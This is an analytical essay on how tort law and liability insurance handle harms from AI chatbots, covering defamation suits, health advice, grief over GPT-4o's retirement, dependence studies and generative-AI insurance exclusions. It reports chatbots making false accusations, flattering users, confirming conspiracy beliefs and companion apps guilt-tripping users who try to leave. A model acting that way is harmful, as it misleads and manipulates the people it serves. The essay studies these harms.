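Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation. It is much older than the modern law of negligence, and it has never required a physical injury. The usual reasons for limiting claims over distress and lost money are weaker here because a court can read the statement and check whether it is true, and only the person or business it identifies can sue, however many people read it.

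Judges have also limited defamation by requiring the claimant to show that the statement reached somebody else. In the United States, private individuals generally have to prove at least carelessness, while public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. These fault rules come from the First Amendment, and they are hard to apply to chatbots because nobody at OpenAI reads a reply before ChatGPT sends it.

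*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be to win a defamation claim over a chatbot's false statement. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him without a trial.

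Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact, given the warnings he had seen. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. Releasing a model that sometimes made mistakes was not enough to prove fault, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. Nor could Walters show any loss, since the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it.

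The warnings therefore helped OpenAI even though Walters had never agreed to its terms, because they affected how Riehl understood the statement. The ruling gives developers a reason to display warnings and keep a record of their efforts to reduce errors, and adding warnings costs less than making a chatbot accurate. But warnings will help a developer less when readers believe the accusation and act on it.

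Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says it lost contracts because customers believed this. The businesses near the California gas leak also lost customers and recovered nothing. Wolf River's loss is financial too, but it can sue because it blames a false statement about itself.

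Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has had more success than Walters. He sued Meta in 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, including a claim that he had taken part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. He then sued Google in Delaware over other false accusations, and on 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

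Starbuck's claims for emotional distress can also proceed, as WFMD's *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026) reports. The judge in Garcia's case had dismissed her distress claim even though her son had died. Starbuck alleges no physical injury, but his distress claims accompany one for defamation, which courts have recognised as a wrong for centuries. He still has to prove what he alleges.

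Proving actual malice may be his biggest difficulty. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines his theory, which relies on output from one of Google's AI tools that supposedly revealed the company's malice. Such output is poor evidence, like ChatGPT's apologies to Brooks. A complaint that the company received and ignored would be much better evidence, because it would show that somebody there knew about the falsehood. The malice rule therefore gives developers a particular reason to act once a named person complains.

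### How developers responded to each kind of error

| Loss | Main obstacle to suing the developer | Developers' measures |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No duty of care for purely financial loss; terms of use | Warnings and usage rules; tests of professional work |
| Health | Proving that the advice caused the injury | Warnings; health tests such as HealthBench |
| Reputation | Proving fault, and that readers believed the statement | Warnings; tests of facts about people; blocks on some names |

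In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health with scoring criteria that 262 doctors helped write. A reply to someone describing an emergency, for instance, might earn points for telling them to get help at once. Another model checks each reply against the criteria. HealthBench appeared a year before the overdose suit and more than a year before those by Winters and Wan's parents, so these suits did not prompt it. OpenAI could have foreseen such suits, but it also had a commercial reason to show that its models were good at medicine, and it later launched a health product.

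The test would probably have missed much of what Winters and Wan's parents describe, because its conversations are mostly short. Winters says the advice to see a doctor disappeared over time, and Wan returned to the subject repeatedly. Outside researchers have also tested ChatGPT Health, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026 that examined how it responded to people asking whether they needed emergency care. Its lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, complained that no independent body evaluates such products before the public can use them, according to Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him*.

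Developers also test models on financial and legal work, although people can seldom sue them over it. In OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, experts compare models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and personal financial advisers. Businesses will pay for a model that does this work well, which explains the testing more simply than fear of liability does. But GDPval measures the quality of finished professional work, not how much an ordinary user loses by following a confident wrong answer about tax. To address that risk, OpenAI relies heavily on warnings and on usage rules that forbid people to use its services for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Such rules make it easier to blame the user without improving the accuracy of the answer.

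OpenAI tests its models for false statements about people with PersonQA, a set of factual questions about public figures. In April 2025, while Walters's defamation suit was pending, the company reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of these questions, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. It explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more accurate claims as well as more false ones. OpenAI still released o3, so the suit had not made the company treat false statements about people as a reason to hold back a model. PersonQA is only loosely connected to defamation, since most wrong answers about someone's life, such as a mistaken birthplace, would not damage their reputation.

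OpenAI has also at times blocked ChatGPT from producing certain people's names. This is the clearest example of a measure that protects particular people instead of improving the model. Suppose a model makes false accusations against 1,000 people and five of them threaten to sue. Blocking those five names would remove all the threatened claims but only 0.5% of the false accusations. The model would be just as likely to falsely accuse anyone else. Blocking a name also affects other people who share it, and it prevents users from getting true information about a public figure who might prefer less scrutiny.

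Users cannot tell from a blocked name whether the cause was a threatened defamation suit, a privacy request or a badly set filter. European data-protection law lets people demand the correction or deletion of false information about them, so a developer could have a legal reason to block a name without fearing a defamation claim. But someone who gets a wrong answer to a tax question has no equivalent way to force the developer to deal with the error. The blocks therefore lend some support to the prediction that developers attend to a non-physical harm when people can sue over that harm alone, though this attention may not extend beyond the people who complain.

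Google may face similar pressure over its search summaries. A Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects such liability to make AI search tools stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. This is a forecast in a search-marketing publication, and Google could instead get better at telling the businesses apart. If Manic is right, though, some honest firms will lose customers because the summaries leave them out. Their loss would be purely financial, with no false statement to sue over, which would put them in much the same position as the shops near the gas leak.

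## Grief and dependence: the withdrawal of GPT-4o and the Replika change

People who grieve for a withdrawn chatbot, or gradually come to depend on one, would struggle to put a price on the harm, whereas a firm that loses customers can estimate its loss. Those who become dependent may not know when their dependence began. Developers also face a dilemma, because withdrawing a model can hurt users who are attached to it while protecting others whom it endangers.

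### What users lost

Replika is an app whose users create a companion and treat it as a friend or partner. In 2023 its developer removed erotic role-play, and some users reacted as though their companion had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises research in which users expressed grief and a sense of betrayal. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that this research analysed 118 social media posts, news articles, academic studies and press releases. These sources can show how people described the change, but not how many were distressed or for how long.

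OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general-purpose model, but many users treated it as a companion. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

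OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, that share would be 800,000 people. The figure also understates how many would have liked to use the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

For Lai's study of the first protest, two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye". A creative professional called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business", which is the kind of financial loss that negligence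 law seldom compensates.

Part of the complaint was about how OpenAI had acted. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief. About half of the posts with words such as "forced" used the language of rights, though there were only 31 such posts.

Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Users mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship in 37% of the posts where they gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. They made demands in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these they wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to the model, but they asked for compensation or other redress in only 311, or about 1%. Wu had GPT-4o mini classify the posts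 and has so far checked only its classification of reasons, so the figures for demands are less certain.

Neither study measured how distressed users were or how long the distress lasted. The people who posted were probably among the most upset, and Lai points out that users may exaggerate their grief for a public audience. But the posts show that some people experienced the withdrawal as a bereavement.

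### Withdrawing a harmful model

These users would have little chance of recovering damages for their grief. A language model is not a close relative under *Thing v. La Chusa*, and users would struggle to show that OpenAI had taken on a duty to protect their feelings.

The Raines were suing OpenAI over their son's conversations with GPT-4o. Tort law therefore gave the company a reason to retire the model and almost no reason to consider the people who would miss it. In August 2025, those people got it back within days without a lawsuit. Paying customers evidently had influence that the law did not give them. They used it to bring back a model that OpenAI had corrected for flattery four months earlier, so customer pressure can also work against safety.

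In January, OpenAI explained the final retirement mainly by saying that most people had moved to newer models, which it had improved in response to feedback. But it had earlier listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's advantages over GPT-4o. Wu also quotes a deleted post from November 2025 in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Safety was probably also one reason for replacing the model.

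That creates a problem for any rule that would compensate the grief. In an invented example, 100,000 people are attached to a model, and withdrawing it suddenly would cause each of them $200 of distress, or $20m in total. Keeping it for another year would contribute to four deaths, a loss of $40m. If the families' claims succeed 30% of the time, the developer expects to pay $12m for those deaths.

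Under present law the developer saves that $12m by withdrawing the model. If a class action made it pay for all the grief, withdrawal would cost it $20m and save $12m, so it would do better to keep the model, even though withdrawal would prevent twice as much harm as it caused. Keeping the model might only postpone the grief, since OpenAI would presumably retire it eventually, and some users would be more attached by then.

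Users' attachment can protect a harmful model from removal even without such a rule. Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to turn off a companion they care about even though they believe it is dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards attachment as a safety concern when it leads users to oppose a model's removal. If developers had to pay damages for users' grief, they would also have a financial reason to keep the model available.

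The best reply is that the law could regulate how a developer withdraws a model without penalising the decision to withdraw it. A developer would have to give reasonable notice and help users prepare, and would owe damages only for the extra distress caused by failing to do so. If notice would halve the grief in the example, a developer would owe $10m for failing to give it and nothing otherwise.

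But when a model is dangerous, giving notice prolongs the harm. If the $40m of harm were spread evenly over the year, two weeks' notice would add about $1.5m, far less than the $10m of grief it would avoid. Six months' notice would add $20m, which is too much. A sensible duty would therefore require less notice for more dangerous models, and none in an emergency.

A developer could also make the model safer during the notice period. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it was moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This could protect vulnerable users without taking the model away from everyone. But users resented it, and about a fifth of the posts that made demands in Wu's collection opposed such interventions.

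Knox and colleagues want companies to launch each companion product with a published plan for ending it, so that users know the risk before they become attached. The plan might include insurance to keep the service running or a commitment to release the code. Lai suggests archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Archives and early warnings would do little harm, but continued access would defeat the purpose of withdrawing a dangerous model. A company that had released everything needed to run such a model could no longer withdraw it.

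The two withdrawals of GPT-4o offer only weak evidence about whether notice helps. OpenAI gave almost no notice in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the second withdrawal. This may be because notice gave people time to organise, or because the second withdrawal was permanent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users spent the time building their own versions of the model. That may have softened the loss, but it could also move vulnerable people to systems that nobody monitors.

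### Dependence and loneliness

Users can also suffer because a chatbot stays available. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they stopped talking to it. Other Replika users have described guilt at the thought of deleting theirs. This worry and guilt can make it hard to leave, and over months a user may see less of other people even though no single conversation caused it.

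Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested some of these effects in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

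The main estimates, in points on each scale, were small:

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | no clear difference | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | +0.03 (uncertain) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against free choice | +0.03 | no clear difference | −0.06 | −0.03 |

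The first row needs the most caution because the researchers chose each person's topic and way of talking but not how long they talked. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. Across the trial, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

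Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user about 28. Allan Brooks spent about 14 hours a day on ChatGPT during his delusion. The trial therefore provides little evidence about extreme use, or about dependence that takes years to develop.

The results also suggest that a colder chatbot would not necessarily be safer. The neutral voice was the more professional of the two, yet among people who talked for longer, those using the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those using text. A developer that removed warmth to look careful might lose some of the benefit to users without reducing their dependence.

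That benefit can be considerable. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, partly because users felt heard. They also describe voice assistants that showed promise in helping autistic teenagers manage daily routines and practise conversations. Some of Lai's users said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression. These are self-reports, and nobody can tell how those users would have fared without it. But a court weighing a design's risks against its usefulness would have to take such benefits seriously.

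Fang and colleagues published the trial in March 2025, five months before the Raines sued. Hardly anyone could have sued over dependence alone, so OpenAI's involvement in the trial counts against the idea that developers study only the harms they might have to pay for. This evidence is limited, because Garcia had already sued in October 2024, in a case that concerned a boy's attachment to a chatbot. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its pre-release tests.

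### Weakened judgement

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied a different slow harm, in which people hand over their judgement to a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for cases where the chatbot distorted a user's view of reality, made moral judgements on the user's behalf, or took over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. Asking a chatbot to write every message to a romantic partner might count if the messages did not express what the user felt, but asking for directions would not.

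The researchers had one Claude model discard irrelevant conversations and a more capable one rate the rest from "none" to "severe". They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values or does afterwards. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000.

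Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Some said, "It wasn't me." The true rates may be higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude.

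The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and that figure would include a case rated moderate by the human and severe by the model. The study also analysed each conversation separately, so it could not track a decline in someone's confidence over a year.

Risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with such potential received more approval than average, as did those in which a user had actually adopted a false belief. Users tended to be unhappy only when they had noticed the harm, as with the messages they regretted.

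A developer that trains a model on users' ratings may reward behaviour that weakens those users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On prompts designed to provoke such behaviour, the scoring model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged it. Complaints and lawsuits are unlikely to correct this training problem, since many of the people affected are satisfied.

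### Why tort law misses gradual harms

Knox and colleagues think the law can reach some harms from companion chatbots, mainly deaths and other physical injuries. For a user who becomes isolated and then depressed or anxious, they see only one viable tort claim, outrageous conduct, which is hard to prove. This is slightly too pessimistic for California, where someone who used a chatbot as a therapist might also argue that they had a special relationship. A user who had only grown fond of a chatbot would find that difficult.

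Gradual harms would be hard to sue over even if courts recognised a broader duty. Each person's loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit, like the $200 losses in harm C. There may also be no event that marks when the injury began. Sharma and colleagues compare the process to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades before they notice. By the time a user notices the harm, the deadline for suing may have passed and the company may have replaced the model several times.

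Users also choose to keep talking. Knox and colleagues point out that gamblers rarely succeed when they sue casinos for exploiting their addiction. But choice is not always a good measure of what someone wants. A smoker may want a cigarette now and also want to quit, and a lonely user may want another hour with a companion chatbot while wishing they saw more of their friends. Courts can more easily respect the wish for another hour because the user acted on it.

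Causation may be the hardest problem. Suppose 10% of people become seriously isolated without a chatbot, and heavy use raises this to 12%. Among a million heavy users, 120,000 would be isolated, 20,000 of them because of the chatbot. The chance that the chatbot caused any one person's isolation would be one in six, but civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not. With only these statistics as evidence, all 120,000 would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 20,000 cases it had caused. A suicide can also have many causes, but the family may be able to point to what the chatbot said in the final hours.

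Claims based on specific conduct by the company have better prospects. Knox and colleagues cite research in which companion apps often responded to goodbyes by trying to make users feel guilty or suggesting that they could not leave. A subscriber who kept paying because of such messages might sue under a state law against unfair or deceptive practices. Failure to warn is another possible claim. Courts have mostly rejected suits that blamed video games, fast food or social media for gradual harms, but several have recently let failure-to-warn claims proceed where a company allegedly knew of a danger and did nothing.

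Research on dependence could supply evidence of that knowledge, but OpenAI's researchers and Anthropic published their findings. This may have been easier because the legal claims are weak. A company would have much more to fear from publishing a finding that its chatbot had contributed to a similar number of deaths.

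## How liability insurance defines injury

A developer with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays for lawyers, settlements and damages when someone sues the developer over a harm the policy covers. This gives insurers some influence over safety, because they can charge careless companies more, insist on precautions, or refuse to cover a risk.

Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the invented example of harm A, a death, the developer expects to pay $3m and could prevent the harm for $1m. If an insurer took over the whole risk for a fixed premium, prevention would still cost $1m but would save the developer nothing. The incentive returns if the insurer offers a large enough discount for the precaution, or won't insure a company that doesn't take it.

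An insurer would have little reason to do the same for the distress in harm B, because a $1m discount would avoid only $20,000 in expected claims. So even an insurer that covered distress would pass tort law's ranking of injuries on to the developer unchanged.

### What general liability policies cover

Most American businesses that buy liability insurance start with a commercial general liability policy, which insurers usually base on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). The form's two main parts are Coverage A, which pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, which pays for a list of other wrongs, including libel, slander and invasion of privacy. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, a 2026 law review article by Henson, concludes that such policies would not cover most of the claims in suits over chatbots and social media.

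The form defines bodily injury as bodily injury, sickness or disease, including any death that results. Most courts take this to mean physical harm only. A California appeal court held in 1991 that the ordinary meaning of "bodily" does not include mental or emotional harm. Connecticut's highest court wrote in 2000 that including it would mean defining the term "with an antonym". New York's highest court took the opposite view in *Lavanant v. General Accident Insurance* (1992), as did Maine's in 1996. The minority view is reasonable, since an ordinary reader could take "sickness or disease" to include mental illness. Some courts also count mental harm if it causes physical symptoms. Jacob Irwin's psychosis might therefore be a bodily injury under New York law but not under California law.

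Insurers defend the narrow reading with the same worries about proof and unlimited claims that led courts to restrict suits over distress.

The injury must also result from an "occurrence", which the form defines as an accident. The definition includes repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions, so it might cover an injury that develops over months of conversation. But claimants often allege that a company deliberately designed its product to hold users' attention, and some courts refuse to treat the results of a deliberate act as an accident. Other courts ask whether the company intended the harm. A developer would do better there, because it can intend to keep people talking to a chatbot without intending to harm them.

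Strong evidence that a developer could foresee a suicide helps the family's lawsuit, but it also helps the insurer argue that the death was not an accident. Henson notes, however, that warnings alone do not usually trigger the exclusion for harm that the policyholder expected or intended. Under a 1989 federal appeals decision, the exclusion applies only if the company intended the damage or knew that it would follow directly and immediately. The self-harm flags in Adam Raine's conversations probably do not meet that test, since they showed a risk rather than a certainty.

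Insurers generally have to pay for a company's defence if the complaint contains an allegation that the policy might cover, even a groundless one. Defence costs can be large. In one Texas case, the oil company Anadarko spent more than $100m on them. Claimants often word their complaints to fit the defendant's insurance, which gives them another reason to plead physical injury and carelessness. This incentive is weaker against a company that can pay without an insurer. Allan Brooks's lawyers, for example, accused OpenAI of consciously disregarding users' safety, an accusation that would give an insurer grounds to refuse payment.

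### Three claims under three policies

Technology companies also tend to buy errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. These policies often exclude bodily injury, because insurers assume that mistakes in a service rarely hurt anyone physically and that general liability insurance covers the exceptions. Cyber insurance covers data breaches, hacking and ransomware.

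Suppose a small chatbot company has all three policies and none of them mentions AI. Three users or their families sue it, one over a suicide, one over a delusion that caused no physical injury, and one over wrong tax advice that led to a $5,000 penalty.

| Claim | General liability | Errors and omissions | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Death is a bodily injury, but the insurer may deny that it was an accident | Bodily injury exclusion applies | No data breach |
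| Delusion | No bodily injury in most states | Depends on the policy's definitions | No data breach |
| Tax advice | No bodily injury or property damage | Best chance of cover | No data breach |

Henson doubts that general liability insurance would cover even the suicide, because the physical harm follows from mental harm and some courts treat such injuries as mere symptoms of distress. This seems too pessimistic. An insurer can plausibly describe headaches or lost sleep as symptoms of distress, but it would struggle to say the same of a death. The dispute over whether the death was an accident is a more serious threat to the company's cover.

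The delusion claim is the most likely to be covered by neither policy. General liability insurance doesn't cover it in most states, and Henson expects errors-and-omissions policies not to cover it either. However, the bodily injury exclusion in an errors-and-omissions policy may not be enough to rule out the claim. If the policy uses the usual definition and a court reads it to mean only physical harm, distress is not a bodily injury and the exclusion doesn't apply. The claim would go uncovered if the policy defines bodily injury more broadly in order to exclude more, or if it pays only for clients' financial losses. New York's broader interpretation could therefore bring the claim under a company's general liability policy but exclude it from the errors-and-omissions policy.

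The tax claim fits errors-and-omissions insurance well because a customer lost money through a mistake in a service. It is also the claim the customer is least likely to win, so covering it may cost the insurer little. If the same chatbot had given wrong medical advice, as Scott Winters alleges, the injury would be physical and the claim would fall under the general liability policy.

False accusations fit into a general liability policy more clearly than delusions do. Coverage B follows defamation law closely and lists libel and slander, so a policy could cover a suit like Wolf River Electric's against Google without any bodily injury.

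The law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that cover usually depends more on the legal character of the claim than on the technology involved. It calls this problem "classification risk". The same faulty chatbot could lead to an insured claim or an uninsured one, depending on whom it harmed and how their lawyers worded the claim.

### The generative AI exclusions

Until recently, most policies covered or excluded AI losses without mentioning AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional forms that let insurers exclude harm arising out of generative AI:

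| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and the listed wrongs such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the listed wrongs such as libel |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The Insurance Services Office defines generative AI in both CG 35 08 (*Exclusion*, 2025) and CG 40 48 as a machine-learning system or model that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports that Verisk based this definition on existing ones from government bodies and insurance regulators.

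The definition covers ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI. If an airline's policy included CG 40 47, the airline would lose cover for claims over its chatbot but keep it for claims by passengers who slipped at the check-in desk. A chatbot developer would lose cover for almost everything its users could sue over. The words "arising out of" leave it unclear whether the exclusion applies in harder cases, such as when a customer is injured after a shop used AI to draft its safety instructions.

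CG 40 48 lets an insurer stop covering libel by a chatbot while still covering deaths the chatbot contributes to. ISO has no equivalent form that removes only bodily injury from the general liability policy. The kinds of lawsuits people have filed make this less surprising, even if one expects insurers to worry most about deaths. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which patent claims made up 11.9% of AI-related cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy, personal data and similar wrongs 10.2%.

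Insurers also have a reason to avoid generative AI that has little to do with the type of injury. Lyons points out that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1m claim each year. It expects to pay $10m a year, and if the companies' problems are unrelated, the actual figure will usually be fairly close to that. If the companies all rely on the same model and it fails for all of them together, the average is still $10m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. A small insurer might not survive that year. There is also too little history to know whether 1% is the right figure.

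It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. When ISO released them, the founder of an insurance start-up predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, though his company sells replacement coverage. In April, the law firm Jones Day (2026) told policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption. By July, insurers were filing more requests with state regulators to use the forms, but Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that some insurers might hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

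Later figures suggest growing but limited use of generative AI exclusions. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. By mid-September, the ISO exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Two days later, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers had still not addressed AI in their policies.

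Exclusions are also appearing in errors-and-omissions policies, the type most likely to cover the tax claim. The insurer Berkley has written what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for these policies and those that protect company directors. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A developer whose policies included both CG 40 47 and Berkley's exclusion would have no cover for any of the three claims in the example.

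### Policies that cover AI failures

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. According to Henson, one sold through the Lloyd's of London insurance market covers "deviations from expected AI behaviour", such as false statements and a gradual decline in a model's performance. Munich Re, a German insurer, offers a performance guarantee. Someone has to measure the model's performance to know whether such a guarantee should pay out, which gives companies a reason to test for accuracy.

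Testudo, a start-up that sells insurance through Lloyd's, lists five kinds of loss: financial loss from AI errors, intellectual property and defamation claims, bodily injury, property damage, and leaks of confidential data. Its bodily injury cover includes injuries from relying on or interacting with AI output, which could include a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Henson says the policies she describes are narrower, mainly covering economic losses and perhaps some physical ones. But emotional distress is not on Testudo's list. One insurer told Henson that its AI policy probably would not cover the injuries in her article.

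Testudo also promises customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to buy but limits what the insurer can learn about their safety. In any case, Big "I" reports that Testudo will not yet insure companies that develop generative AI or customise models to sell. It insures businesses that use other companies' models, for example in customer service.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is meant to connect insurance with testing. If insurers required companies to meet a standard like this, the choice of tests would matter as much as the policy's definition of injury. A company could pass every test for leaked data and false answers even if its chatbot made lonely users more isolated.

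### Henson's proposal

Henson wants insurers to offer a separate policy for these harms. It would define injury to include mental and emotional harm, physical injuries that result from it, and injuries that users inflict on others, including mass shootings. It would also define an occurrence broadly and keep exclusions narrow. She leaves open how insurers could make it profitable.

She rejects the argument that emotional harm is too uncertain to insure. Insurers at Lloyd's already divide enormous risks into small shares, and they insure ships even though some owners sink their own to collect the money. If insurers can manage that fraud, she argues, they can manage exaggerated claims of distress.

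The comparison with marine insurance helps with fraud but not with the fear of many claims at once, since shipowners who sink their own ships do not all do so at the same time. Some of the worries she answers also come from health insurance, where people might buy cover because they expect to need treatment. A developer's liability policy raises a different moral hazard, which is that the developer may take less care once the insurer is paying. Discounts and required precautions could reduce that risk, but only if the insurer can tell a safe chatbot from a dangerous one.

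Her other suggestion is parametric insurance, which pays when a measurement passes a set level, without requiring proof of loss. Hurricane policies, for example, pay out at a certain wind speed. An equivalent for chatbots might pay when the number of conversations that a classifier flags for self-harm passes some threshold. Hurricane policyholders can't control the wind, but a developer can adjust its own classifier, so the insurer would need an independent measurement. The payment would also go to the developer, which might not pass any of it on to users.

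Dedicated policies might still change the incentives indirectly. Henson draws on work by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who found that courts consider whether insurance is available when deciding how far to extend liability. If developers could buy affordable cover, judges would have less reason to limit claims for distress on the ground that nobody can insure against them. If courts then let enough people sue that the success rate of claims like harm B reached 5%, the insurer's expected payments would reach $1m, and it would start to be worthwhile for the insurer to demand a $1m precaution.

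### Whether insurers influence developers

An exclusion affects small and large developers differently. A large company without cover for harm A still expects to pay $3m, so it gains by spending $1m on prevention. A start-up with $2m in assets can lose only that $2m, so its expected loss is 30% of $2m, or $600,000, which is less than the cost of prevention. An insurer willing to cover the start-up could restore the incentive by requiring the precaution, but an insurer that excludes generative AI has no reason to ask about the precaution.

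Henson warns that small firms without cover may go bankrupt. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in 2026, and in October 40 state attorneys general asked the judge to protect its young users and their data, according to *States Seek Children's Data Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Knauth, 2026). The bankruptcy does not show that lawsuits or a lack of insurance caused the company's problems. But claimants against a bankrupt company generally compete with its other creditors, so how much they receive can depend on whether it has insurance.

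The largest developers can pay most claims themselves. Some companies set up a captive, an insurance company they own, to hold money for risks that outside insurers exclude. Others agree to pay the first part of every loss before an insurer contributes. Fenwick recommends that companies consider both for AI. A captive can help a developer plan for losses, but it is not an independent insurer that might insist on safer behaviour.

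Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed in October 2026, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a severe incident could expose the company to liability, and that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

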